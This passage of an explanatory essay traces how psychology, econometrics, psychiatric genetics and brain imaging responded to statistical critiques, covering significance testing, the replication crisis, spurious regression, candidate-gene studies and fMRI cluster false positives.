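The default definition of measurement changed after 1940 in a way that protected existing practice. Stevens's definition still underlies psychological measurement, according to *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, and *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* reports that most psychology students learn his four scales and that many come away confused about the rules. Researchers still average ordinal scores. David Krantz, who helped develop conjoint measurement, and Thomas Wallsten wrote in a passage quoted in *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* (2019) that "hardly anyone" now insists on an interval scale before doing statistics. However, specialists who build large tests adopted item response theory, whose models can fail to fit the data.

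Psychologists have narrowed their claims more in principle than in practice. Careful test developers now give evidence for a particular interpretation of the scores, where their predecessors simply called a test valid. But researchers still write that a scale "measures" anxiety, and report that one group is so many points more anxious than another, without saying that the size of the gap depends on an untested assumption.

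Few psychologists have gone back over old results. Jessica Flake, Jolynn Pek and Eric Hehman (2017) reviewed a sample of articles from a leading journal of social and personality psychology and found that authors often supported a scale with only a coefficient showing how well its questions agree with one another, which is evidence of reliability but not of construct validity. Ian Hussey and Sean Hughes (2020) then tested 26 widely used scales on a very large data set, and 88 per cent looked good by that coefficient alone. Only one scale (4 per cent) passed every check when they also tested whether scores were stable on retesting, whether the questions grouped as their designers intended, and whether the scale worked alike for men and women and for younger and older people. This result exaggerates how bad the scales are, because the cutoffs are conventions and a scale that narrowly misses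 one fails the whole set. It is still a poor record on checks that psychologists themselves recommend, and none of those checks tests whether the attribute is a quantity.

*What are we really measuring?* concludes that psychologists "largely ignored rather than refuted" Michell. That is fair to most users of tests but less fair to specialists, since five psychologists published commentaries on his 1997 paper and Michell (1997) answered them all. The field as a whole accepted the physicists' critique in a weakened form. Stevens conceded that scales differ in what their numbers can show, and psychologists learned the names of his four types of scale but kept averaging their scores. The physicists were wrong to demand direct addition, and their critique doesn't apply to tests used only to rank or predict. It does apply to claims about how much more anxious or intelligent one person is than another,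 and nobody has done the experiments needed to test most of those claims.

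## Why has significance testing survived its critics?

Psychologists almost always analyse questionnaire scores by comparing two groups, calculating a *p-value*, and calling the difference "statistically significant" if the p-value is below 0.05. Few psychology articles reported such a test before 1940. By the mid-1950s more than 80 per cent of articles in four leading journals did, and the figure is now close to 100 per cent, according to *Statistical Rituals* (Gigerenzer, 2018). Medical researchers and economists use the same procedure, which statisticians have attacked since at least 1938.

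### What a p-value says

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the *null hypothesis*, usually that there is no effect, is true. Gigerenzer's example is a die that shows a six on each of two throws. A fair die does this once in 36 pairs of throws, so the p-value is about 0.03 and the result is significant. This does not mean that the next two throws have a 97 per cent chance of being sixes, or that the die is 97 per cent likely to be loaded. How likely it is to be loaded also depends on where it came from. A die from a new board game is probably fair even after two sixes, but one that belongs to a man who has just won a lot of money with it may not be.

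In 1994 the psychologist Jacob Cohen made the same point in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, using a screening test for schizophrenia. The test detects 95 per cent of people with the illness and wrongly flags 3 per cent of people without it. A positive result is therefore significant evidence against the hypothesis that a patient is well. But only about 2 per cent of adults have schizophrenia. Among 1,000 adults, the test flags 19 of the 20 who are ill and about 29 of the 980 who are not, so about 60 per cent of those flagged are well.

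Many researchers misunderstand p-values. In 1986 Michael Oakes showed 70 British academic psychologists six false statements about a result with a p-value of 0.01, and 68 of them accepted at least one. Forty-two agreed that repeating the experiment many times would give a significant result 99 per cent of the time. Gigerenzer pooled this survey with later ones and found the same belief in 20 per cent of psychologists who taught statistics or methods and 39 per cent of other academic psychologists. In some of the surveys fewer than one person in nine replied. People who understood statistics were probably more willing to answer, so the true figures may be higher.

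All this is a complaint about misuse, and better teaching might cure it.

### Low power

The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. In 1962 Cohen reviewed a year of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology* and found that the median study had a 46 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. In 2012 Marjan Bakker and colleagues estimated the typical power of psychology studies at around 35 per cent, assuming 40 participants and an effect of half a standard deviation.

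Suppose a training course really raises IQ scores by 7.5 points, half the usual standard deviation of 15. A researcher who compares 20 people who took the course with 20 who did not has about a one-in-three chance of a significant result. To raise that chance to 80 per cent, she would need about 64 people in each group. With only 20 in each group, the difference has to reach about 9.6 points to be significant, so any study of this size that finds a significant benefit overstates it by at least 28 per cent.

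Low power also makes a significant result less believable. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 35 per cent power and a threshold of 5 per cent. They would detect 35 of the 100 real effects and get false alarms from 45 of the 900 false hypotheses. Only 35 of their 80 significant results, or about 44 per cent, would be true. The threshold limits how many false hypotheses pass the test, but many readers take it as a limit on how many of the passing hypotheses are false. That proportion depends heavily on the share of tested hypotheses that are true, which nobody knows. If half were true, about 88 per cent of the significant results would be too.

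### Meehl's paradox

Larger samples increase power, but Paul Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that they make a different problem worse, because a null hypothesis of exactly no difference is almost always false in psychology. Children whose fathers differ in religion, for example, also differ a little in social class, schooling and much else, and some of these differences will affect almost any score. He and David Lykken analysed data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, with 45 variables such as birth order, choice of college and interest in woodworking, and found a significant association in 91 per cent of the pairs of variables.

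Most psychological theories predict only the direction of a difference. If some difference always exists, a large enough study will find it, and even a worthless theory has a 50 per cent chance of predicting its direction. Meehl compared this to a weather theory that correctly forecasts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April. The difference may also be too small to matter. A study with about 39,000 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of getting a significant result from a true gap of 0.3 IQ points.

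Physicists usually use the number their theory predicts as the null hypothesis. As their instruments improve, a false theory becomes less likely to pass the test, whereas in psychology better experiments make the test easier to pass. Meehl italicized this point in his first paragraph, but a statistics blogger admitted in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) to missing it on earlier readings.

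This is an invalidating critique in the full sense, because more careful research makes the test weaker. But Meehl conceded that the argument was less convincing for experiments that assign people to groups at random, although he still believed it. The argument also applies less to practical questions than to theories. A patient who learns that a drug helps rather than harms has learned something useful, even if pharmacologists could have guessed that its effect was not exactly zero.

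The calculation that 44 per cent of significant results are true assumed 900 effects of zero. It is compatible with Meehl's premise that no effect is exactly zero if those 900 effects are taken to be too small to matter. Otherwise the two seem to conflict, because if no effect is exactly zero, then strictly speaking no significant result is a false alarm. A study of 40 people can hardly distinguish an effect too small to matter from zero, while a study of 80,000 may well detect it, leading researchers to report a discovery.

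### The null ritual

Gigerenzer blames the textbooks. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who popularised significance tests in the 1920s, tested a single hypothesis and left the verdict to the researcher's judgement. In 1956 he wrote that no scientific worker "has a fixed level of significance" for all circumstances. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted researchers to state two rival hypotheses and decide in advance what rates of false positives and missed effects they would tolerate. Their test ends in a decision, such as stopping a factory's production when a sample contains too many faulty parts. Fisher called Neyman's theory "childish", and Neyman replied that some of Fisher's tests were "worse than useless".

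Textbook writers merged the two approaches and rarely told students that there had been a dispute. The 1965 edition of J. P. Guilford's bestseller cites about 100 authors but neither Neyman nor Pearson. Gigerenzer calls the result the *null ritual*. The researcher assumes no difference, without saying what her own hypothesis predicts. She accepts her hypothesis if the p-value is below 5 per cent, and she follows this procedure every time, without considering statistical power. Gigerenzer (2004) recalls asking a textbook author why he had produced an "inconsistent hybrid" and removed his chapter on Bayesian methods, which start from a prior probability for each hypothesis. Gigerenzer thinks this was partly because publishers wanted a single recipe.

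*The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson* (2025) disputes Gigerenzer's history, arguing that psychologists never adopted anything from Neyman and Pearson and practise "pure Fisher". The philosophy blog post *Gigerenzer at the PSA* (2016) objects that each school is open to rival interpretations, so it is unclear what teaching a "toolbox" of them all would mean. Neither objection justifies the practice, since everyone in this dispute agrees that psychologists neglected statistical power.

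Gigerenzer also cites low statistical power as evidence that researchers sincerely believe in the ritual. If they only wanted publishable results, he says, they would design studies likely to produce them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because several small studies can have a better chance of producing a significant result than one large study. With a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations and a budget of 100 participants, one study with all 100 has about a 17 per cent chance of a significant result. Five studies of 20 people have about a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one, and the researcher can leave the others unpublished. Gigerenzer mentions this possibility but doubts that many researchers reason this way. His better evidence is a story about Geoffrey Loftus, who as editor of *Memory & Cognition* in the 1990s told authors they could leave out p-values. Many insisted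 on keeping them.

### Advice without effect

In *Do studies of statistical power have an effect* (1989), Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer re-examined the journal that Cohen had studied. Median power had fallen from 46 per cent in 1960 to 37 per cent in 1984, and only two of 64 experiments mentioned power. A reform had caused the fall. Researchers had begun to use stricter thresholds when they ran several tests, but had not enlarged their samples to compensate.

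Cohen's 1994 article prompted the American Psychological Association to set up a task force, with Cohen as one of its chairmen and Meehl as one of its advisers. Some of their allies hoped for a ban on significance tests, but the task force's 1999 report, written by Leland Wilkinson, said there were enough counterexamples "to justify forbearance". *Statistical Methods in Psychology Journals*, as the report was titled, recommended that authors give effect sizes and confidence intervals and explain how they had chosen their sample size. It also acknowledged that the association's publication manual had encouraged authors to report effect sizes since 1994, with negligible results. The association put several of the recommendations into its 2001 manual, but Rink Hoekstra and colleagues found little change in what authors did.

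The association domesticated Cohen's criticism, granting most of it while authors went on as before. The Association for Psychological Science's *There's Life Beyond .05* blames the combined influence of teaching, textbooks, software and journal rules, all centred on significance tests. A psychologist who admired Cohen suggests in *The Earth is Flat* (2019) that Cohen had chosen the wrong target. He complained that researchers were rejecting hypotheses everyone knew to be false, which sounds harmless. Psychologists were finally shaken when they learned that many of their published effects might not exist.

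### The replication crisis

In 2011 a leading journal of social psychology published nine experiments by Daryl Bem, most of which appeared to show that people can sense the future. His statistics followed the usual conventions. The same year Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed how easily those conventions produce false alarms. Measuring five unrelated outcomes and reporting whichever is significant raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 per cent to 23 per cent. Checking the p-value five times as the data come in, and stopping if it drops below 0.05, raises the chance from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. Psychologists call this *p-hacking*, and researchers can do it without meaning to deceive anyone.

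For decades, over 90 per cent of articles in major psychology journals reported significant results. With a typical power of 35 per cent, only about 35 per cent of studies should produce significant results even if every hypothesis is true. The excess had to come from selective publication, p-hacking, or both.

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of some 270 researchers, repeated 100 published psychology studies and reported the results in 2015. Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that 97 per cent of the original studies had significant results but only 36 per cent of the replications did, and that the effects in the replications were about half as large. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues objected that some replications had departed from the original procedures. Those departures could explain some failures, but they hardly explain why the effects shrank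 so consistently.

Later projects covered fields beyond psychology. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported in 2025 that between 15 and 45 per cent of its repeats of 47 biomedical laboratory experiments succeeded, depending on the criterion. The largest recent effort in the social sciences is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which Hochstrasser (2026) describes in *Reproducibility isn’t everything* as a seven-year project. Dolan (2026) reported in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* that about half of the findings SCORE retested held up, with similar rates in psychology, economics, education, business, sociology and political science.

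Whether a finding has "held up" is hard to define. The figure of 36 per cent comes from counting significant p-values, so the reformers measured the crisis with the tool under suspicion. If an original study has a p-value of exactly 0.05 and estimated the effect correctly, a repeat of the same size has only a 50 per cent chance of being significant. In *Evaluation of replication success*, Rubén López-Nicolás (2026) reanalysed the 274 effects that SCORE had tested and found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often could not settle whether the replication had succeeded. Methods that combined the two rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59 to 81 per cent of pairs, which is higher than the success rate of half. But the combined estimates lay much closer to the replication than to the original, so the published effects were still too large.

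### Preregistration and registered reports

*Preregistration* means publishing the hypothesis, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Medical researchers had been doing this for clinical trials since at least 2000. Many psychologists adopted it after 2011, and the registry that many of them use now holds more than 100,000 plans. The aim is to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing its results. Vaccaro illustrates the danger by testing language models for *anchoring*, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment with different models, wordings and rules for outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse, so a researcher who reported only one version could have defended either conclusion.

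With a *registered report*, a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the article whatever the results. This removes both the reward for significant results and the opportunity to hunt for them. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles and 44 per cent of the registered reports. Researchers chose the format themselves, and many of the registered reports were replications, which people tend to attempt when they doubt an effect. Even so, the 52-point gap is too wide for scepticism about a few effects to explain all of it.

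Funders have helped too. Ten years ago, the Dutch Research Council became the first national funder to offer grants for replication, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026).

These reforms do not guarantee that the published numbers are right. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on teams that reran the analyses of 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. They fully reproduced 58 per cent when they started from the authors' final data set, but only 28 per cent when they started from the raw data. Results diverge further from the originals when analysts make their own choices. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) examined 82 social science studies. Human reanalysts reached the original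 conclusion 83 per cent of the time but came close to the original effect size only 28 per cent of the time. A language model given the same task reached the original conclusion 95 per cent of the time and came close to the effect size 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because it kept closer to the published paper.

### The journal that banned p-values

In 2015 David Trafimow and Michael Marks, the editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, banned p-values and confidence intervals from their journal. They asked for larger samples and fuller descriptive statistics instead.

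Ronald Fricker and colleagues (2019) read the 31 articles that Basic and Applied Social Psychology published in 2016, the year after it banned significance tests. Several authors drew stronger conclusions than their data would have supported under a significance test, and readers often lacked the information to notice. Authors also described differences between groups in their samples as if they held for people in general. These findings count against the expectation that researchers would judge evidence better without significance tests, but they cover only one year of one journal. Fricker and colleagues also judged the articles by the standard that the editors had rejected, and they could not show that the ban had made anything worse because they did not compare the articles with earlier volumes.

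### In defence of the test

Significance tests are good at limiting how often people act on noise. Suppose a company names the outcome and sample size of a drug trial in advance and uses the usual two-sided 5 per cent threshold. If the drug does nothing, the trial has a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring it, and the chance that two such trials both favour it is about 1 in 1,600. Calculating these chances doesn't require an estimate of how likely the drug was to work. Neyman and Pearson meant people to use tests in roughly this way. The error rates no longer hold if the company changes which outcome it measures or stops early without having planned to.

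Psychologists misread the proposed replacements as well. When Hoekstra and colleagues showed 118 researchers six false statements about a confidence interval in 2014, only 3 per cent recognised that all six were false. A 95 per cent interval excludes zero exactly when the matching p-value is below 0.05, so a researcher who checks only whether the interval contains zero is repeating the significance test. *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, do not protect against a researcher trying five outcomes and reporting the best. Cohen himself told readers not to look for a "magic alternative". He still thought tests were useful for checking whether an effect exceeds some size that matters, or for testing a number that a theory predicts.

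### Conduct and tool

Unlike preregistration, which changes only how researchers behave, some proposals change the test itself. In 2017 Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed lowering the significance threshold for new discoveries from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The example of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, shows what each kind of reform could achieve. The p-hacking row is based on the assumption that p-hacking raises the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent and lets researchers find 60 of the 100 real effects.

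| Situation | Real effects found | False alarms | Share of significant results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% power, 5% threshold, no p-hacking | 35 | 45 | 44% |
| The same studies with p-hacking | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Larger samples, 80% power | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 0.5% threshold, original samples | 11 | 4.5 | 71% |

The stricter threshold gives the most trustworthy results but misses 89 of the 100 real effects unless researchers recruit more people. To keep 80 per cent power, they need samples about 70 per cent larger. Stopping p-hacking takes far fewer resources, and until researchers stop, false positives will be more common than any threshold implies.

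Psychologists have therefore done much to address the criticism of their conduct, but they still use significance testing by default. Registered reports narrow what an author can claim, and the replication projects retested published results on new data. Yet an author who preregisters a study usually preregisters a significance test. This is defensible where the test controls errors in a planned decision.

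Preregistration and larger samples do not answer Meehl's criticism, because they leave the typical prediction at "this group will score higher". A flawless study with enough participants would still support a worthless theory about half the time. Only theories that predict amounts would avoid this problem. Meehl doubted that psychologists could write such theories yet, and doing so would be hard with scales that may not measure amounts at all.

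## When have fields given up an invalid tool?

Three fields changed more than finance, which kept variance as its measure of risk, or psychology, which kept the significance test even after the replication crisis. Economists stopped trusting ordinary regressions between series that drift over time. Psychiatric geneticists largely stopped testing one preselected gene at a time, and the makers of brain-imaging software replaced the settings and assumptions behind their most popular test. The critics were largely right in each case, and their first warnings came more than ten years before practice changed.

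### Regression on trending series

In 1926 the British statistician Udny Yule asked why yearly figures often produce high correlations that make no sense. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English and Welsh marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate both fell, with a correlation of 0.95, although nobody thought church weddings caused deaths. As Johansen (2007) recounts in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, Yule also simulated pairs of independent drifting series. The correlations between them did not seem to settle at zero or any other value.

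Economists went on regressing one trending series on another for almost fifty years. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated two independent random walks of 50 steps, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. Researchers usually call a slope significant if its *t-statistic*, the estimated slope divided by its standard error, is more than about 2 in either direction. About 5 of the 100 slopes should have been significant by this test, but 77 were. When Granger and Newbold used five unrelated random walks to explain a sixth, 96 per cent of the regressions were significant, and on average the regressions appeared to explain 59 per cent of the variance.

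The t-statistic misleads because the formula for the standard error treats each year's error as a fresh draw. In a random walk only the changes are fresh, so each observation mostly repeats the one before. Maurice Kendall had published a formula in 1954 that shows how much information this destroys. Suppose two independent series each carry over a fraction φ of last year's value and add a random shock. Over *n* years, the variance of the correlation between them is roughly

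(1/*n*) × (1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²).

With 20 years of data, the variance is 0.05 if nothing carries over from one year to the next and 0.48 if φ is 0.9. At 0.9, the 20 observations give about as much information as two independent ones. The formula fails for a random walk, where φ is 1, because it divides by zero.

Collecting more data makes the problem worse. Peter Phillips proved in 1986 that the t-statistic in such a regression grows without limit as the series get longer (Giles 2015). R-bloggers' *Spurious correlations and random walks* shows this in simulated pairs of independent random walks.

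| Length of series | Average size of correlation | Average size of t-statistic | Share significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.41 | 3.6 | 71% |
| 500 | 0.37 | 10.6 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 0.39 | 23.4 | 97% |

With independent observations, chance correlations shrink towards zero as the sample grows, so a correlation of 0.4 is far stronger evidence in a sample of 2,000 than in one of 50. Chance correlations between random walks stay about the same size as the sample grows, but the t-statistic for a given correlation still increases with sample size.

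### Unit roots and cointegration

As a stopgap, Granger and Newbold recommended regressing the yearly changes on each other instead of the levels. In their simulations with random walks, this cut the rate of false findings to between 2 and 10 per cent. They also cited D. K. Sheppard's attempt to explain British consumption from 1947 to 1962 by the money stock and one category of spending. The regression on levels fit almost perfectly, with a corrected R² of 0.99, but the regression on changes had a corrected R² of −0.03, which means it explained nothing.

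Using only changes in the series discards any lasting relationship between their levels, and economic theories are often about such relationships. Economists therefore needed to know which series were random walks and which of those moved together.

David Dickey and Wayne Fuller provided a test for the first question in 1979. It regresses each change in a series on the previous level. If the series tends to return to an average, high values precede falls, and the slope is negative. In a random walk the slope is zero. This is called a *unit root* test because a random walk's coefficient on its previous value is exactly one. The usual t-table does not apply here either, so Dickey and Fuller worked out a new one. To reject a random walk in a large sample, the standard version of the test requires a t-statistic below about −2.86, compared with −1.65 in the ordinary table.

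Granger and Robert Engle, the inventor of ARCH, answered the second question in 1987 with *cointegration*. Two series are cointegrated if each wanders like a random walk but some combination of them does not. Wheat prices in two neighbouring towns are a simple example. Either price may drift anywhere over the years, but merchants will ship wheat from the town where it is cheap to the one where it is expensive whenever the gap exceeds the cost of transport, so the gap keeps returning to its usual size.

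To check this, an economist regresses one price on the other and applies a unit root test to the errors. The threshold is stricter, about −3.34, because least squares has already picked the line that makes the errors look as small as possible. If the series pass, the regression on levels is valid and unusually precise, because halving the error of the slope takes only twice as much data instead of the usual four times. The economist can then model the price changes and the gap together. For example, if the price in the more expensive town falls each week by 30 per cent of the excess gap, an excess of 10 cents predicts a fall of 3 cents. Economists could therefore keep their data, theories and least squares, as long as they tested first.

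Econometrics absorbed this criticism about as completely as any field in the history of statistics has. Its courses now teach unit roots and cointegration as standard, and a close fit between two trending series no longer counts as evidence by itself. Granger's chapter in *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* reports that economists reacted to the simulation by reassessing many earlier findings, though he was not a neutral source. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long American series, including output, wages and prices, and could not reject a unit root in 13 of them.

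Economists can rarely tell from fifty years of data whether a series carries over 95 per cent of its previous value or all of it, so even careful ones may still disagree about whether a regression is spurious.

### Why did Yule's warning wait?

Granger and Newbold noted in 1974 that virtually every econometrics textbook cautioned against errors that are correlated from one year to the next. Economists also had a standard check, the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is near 2 when successive errors are uncorrelated and near 0 when they have a strong positive correlation. They reported values as low as 0.09 beside their equations and interpreted the equations anyway.

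Yule's warning probably came at a bad time. Statisticians had been using differences to remove trends since before the First World War, but progress with that method was slowing by the mid-1920s, according to Mills (2011) in *Nonsense Correlations, Random Shocks and Induced Cycles*. Yule could tell economists that their correlations were nonsense, but not how to study long-run relationships without them. Most economists also couldn't see the scale of the problem for themselves, because simulating thousands of series by hand was impractical.

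Granger and Newbold also blamed the attitude of some econometricians, who seemed to them to think a good theory was one that "appears inherently correct and thus does not need testing". That may be unfair to economists who had good reasons for their equations, but knowing the statistics did not prevent mistakes. In 1969 Kendall and two colleagues reported that car production and commodity prices predicted London share prices more than a year ahead, even though the danger followed from Kendall's own formula. Newbold and George Box criticized that work in 1971, and the experience led to the 1974 simulation.

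### Candidate genes

Twin studies attribute about 37 per cent of the variation in people's risk of depression to genes. In the 1990s, reading one stretch of a person's DNA was expensive, so researchers chose in advance a *candidate gene* that seemed biologically relevant. They then compared how often depressed and healthy people carried a particular version of it. The favourite was SLC6A4, which helps to transport serotonin, the chemical that many antidepressants act on. Studies suggested that people with a "short" version were at greater risk, especially after childhood trauma (University of Colorado Boulder, *Do depression genes exist?*, 2019).

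Other teams often failed to repeat such findings. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events raised the risk of depression more in people with the short version of the gene, so earlier studies might have disagreed because their participants had experienced different amounts of stress. Researchers had cited the paper more than 8,000 times by 2018. The explanation was reasonable, but it could also account for almost any failed replication. Others proposed that earlier teams had studied the right gene but tested the wrong variant within it.

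The samples were far too small. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed 103 studies of genes and environments from 2000 to 2009, and the median sample was 345 people. The strongest single variant in a 2018 study of about 480,000 people raised the odds of depression by only 4.4 per cent. Detecting an effect of that size 80 per cent of the time takes about 34,000 people, even at the lenient 5 per cent significance threshold. A study of 345 people would have about a 6 per cent chance of detecting it, barely above the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and about a fifth of the significant results from such studies would point in the wrong direction.

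Researchers also had room for p-hacking. A team with three variants, three definitions of depression and three kinds of stress could choose from 27 tests and, if the tests were independent, had a 75 per cent chance of at least one significant result by luck. The published record suggests that p-hacking was common. Duncan and Keller found that 96 per cent of the studies reporting a new kind of interaction had significant results, but only 27 per cent of the replication attempts did.

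Differences in ancestry could also produce false associations. Eric Lander and Nicholas Schork warned in 1994 that a study in San Francisco could find a "gene" for eating with chopsticks, because any variant more common among people of Asian descent would be associated with the skill.

### A threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸

When cheap DNA chips arrived in the 2000s, geneticists no longer had to guess which genes to test. A *genome-wide association study* tests common variants across all the chromosomes at once. At the 5 per cent threshold, a million tests would produce about 50,000 false positives, so geneticists divided 0.05 by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants, and required a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The stricter threshold requires samples about five times as large. Detecting the strongest depression variant 80 per cent of the time takes roughly 170,000 people, more than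 any single laboratory can recruit, so research groups had to pool their data.

*Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression*, a 2015 review, observed that genome-wide studies had quickly replaced candidate-gene studies but had not clearly identified any variants for depression either. Most researchers responded by collecting larger samples rather than returning to candidate genes. Genome-wide studies have now linked dozens to hundreds of places in the genome to depression, each with a very small effect.

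In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues retested the old findings. They identified 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times for links to depression, and preregistered a test of them in samples of 62,000 to 443,000 people. They made the test easy to pass by using a significance threshold of about 0.003 instead of 5 × 10⁻⁸. They tested the 16 most-studied variants against eight measures of depression, and only one result passed, for a variant that changed current symptom scores by less than 2 per cent. Chance alone would produce about 0.4 such results in that many tests. No variant interacted with trauma or poverty, and as a group the 18 genes did no better than other genes.

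Defenders of the older studies had argued that large samples measure depression badly. Border and colleagues tested this objection by simulating data in which coin tosses decided half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma exposures. They found that they would still almost certainly have detected an effect large enough for small studies to detect. They had also found the expected effect of childhood trauma, which raised the odds of depression by about two-thirds. One gene, DRD2, remains a possible exception because it was associated with depression in one large data set but not in another, but the older claims about the other genes are now hard to defend.

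Psychiatric genetics passes all three checks. Genome-wide studies became the default, and their strict significance threshold limited what geneticists can claim. Some journals also tightened their standards for the older candidate-gene studies. From 2012, *Behavior Genetics* expected candidate-gene findings to come with a replication. Border and colleagues then re-examined the old results unusually directly, by retesting the most popular claims from 25 years of research on new data.

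Researchers outside the large consortia still use the candidate-gene method. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2014 review, counted more than 1,500 papers on genetic associations with depression, covering almost 200 genes, and Border and colleagues found no decline in candidate-gene studies up to 2016. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) collected studies from 2012 to 2019. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, a 2021 study in north-western Pakistan, found no association but still recommended studying the same six genes in more detail. The method probably survives largely because a small laboratory can afford to test six genes but not to recruit 170,000 people. Reviewers have become warier. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, from June 2026, still gathers candidate-gene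 results but calls it statistically unlikely that any single variant has a large and reliable interaction with exercise.

### Clusters in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain, called *voxels*. If a researcher tests 40,000 voxels at a threshold of 0.001, about 40 will appear active by chance. Correcting for this voxel by voxel limits false positives but misses many real effects. Most researchers therefore use *cluster inference*. They mark every voxel that passes a first threshold, then test whether any clump of marked voxels is larger than noise would produce. The test should find a false clump in only 5 per cent of studies with no real effect.

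The answer depends on how similar the noise is in nearby voxels, since smoother noise makes larger clumps. The standard software assumed that this similarity falls with distance in the shape of a normal curve and is the same throughout the brain. Researchers had mostly checked such assumptions on simulated data, because scanning hundreds of people just to test the software was too expensive.

By the 2010s laboratories were sharing their scans. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson used scans of 396 healthy people in Beijing and Cambridge who had no task to do in the scanner. They pretended that a task had taken place at set times, drew groups of people at random, and ran the analysis a real study would use, so any significant cluster had to be a false positive. They did this 1,000 times for each combination of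 settings in the three most popular software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), covered 3 million analyses.

In the published study, up to 70 per cent of the analyses with a first threshold of 0.01 found at least one false cluster. At 0.001, the rates were much closer to 5 per cent but usually still above it. Many researchers used an informal rule, a threshold of 0.001 and at least ten neighbouring voxels, which gave a false result 50 to 90 per cent of the time in most of the software.

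The main cause was another heavy tail, because the correlation between voxels faded much more slowly with distance than the assumed normal curve. If the correlation followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, two voxels 20 millimetres apart would have a correlation of 0.0003. If half of the correlation instead faded exponentially over a scale of 10 millimetres, the figure would be about 0.07, some 200 times as high. A lenient first threshold produces large clumps, which extend over the distances where the assumption is most wrong.

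Eklund and colleagues recommended a *permutation test*, which avoids the assumption. If two groups do not differ, swapping people between them should not matter, so the computer shuffles people between the groups thousands of times and records the largest cluster each time. To count as real, a cluster in the original data must be larger than 95 per cent of these. The test gave the right error rate for comparisons between two groups, but sometimes gave too many false alarms when there was only one group.

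### The developers reply

The 2016 paper also stated that its results cast doubt on the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the number ever published. Newspapers took this to mean the whole field was suspect. Thomas Nichols, a co-author, said he regretted the number and published a rough correction in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). He estimated that about 15,000 papers used cluster inference with a correction for multiple tests, and that about 3,500 of those used a first threshold of 0.01 or looser. Another 13,000 made no correction at all, arguably the worse problem. The journal at first declined to print an erratum because it corrected an interpretation rather than a fact, but later agreed.

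AFNI's developers thought the paper was alarmist. In *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), Cox, Chen and colleagues objected that 70 per cent was the worst result, and that by the same standard the permutation test had an error rate of "up to 40%". Typical rates were 15 to 40 per cent at the looser threshold and 5 to 15 per cent at the stricter one. A 15-year-old bug in AFNI, which some reports blamed for the problem, had added at most about 5 percentage points. The developers were right that a typical figure is more informative than a maximum, but 15 to 40 per cent is still three to eight times the nominal rate of 5 per cent.

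SPM's developers took the results as an endorsement. In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston (2017) pointed out that the theory holds only for high thresholds and called its failure at low ones "well known". Specialists did know about it. A reply on FSL's mailing list, reposted by YNiC, traces warnings about the 0.01 threshold back to 2003, and *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses* recommended 0.001 as the default limit in 2014. Yet FSL's default was still 0.01, and most users kept their software's default. In a sample of 480 studies that Nichols used for his estimate, 65 per cent of those run in FSL had a threshold of 0.01, and 69 per cent of those run in SPM had SPM's default of 0.001.

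Flandin and Friston also objected that every person in the simulation had the same pretend task, so a real signal that matched its timing could be counted as a false positive. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) gave each person a different random timing, and the error rates were, if anything, higher. The paper traced the permutation test's failures largely to signals from large veins, which cleaning the data could remove.

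The software changed quickly. AFNI's developers conceded that the heavy tails mattered, and by January 2017 they had added a permutation test and a noise model with a longer tail. On 25 April 2017, FSL raised its default threshold from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations, equivalent to lowering the p-value threshold from 0.01 to 0.001. FSL made this change less than a year after the paper that made headlines, though 14 years after the first of those warnings.

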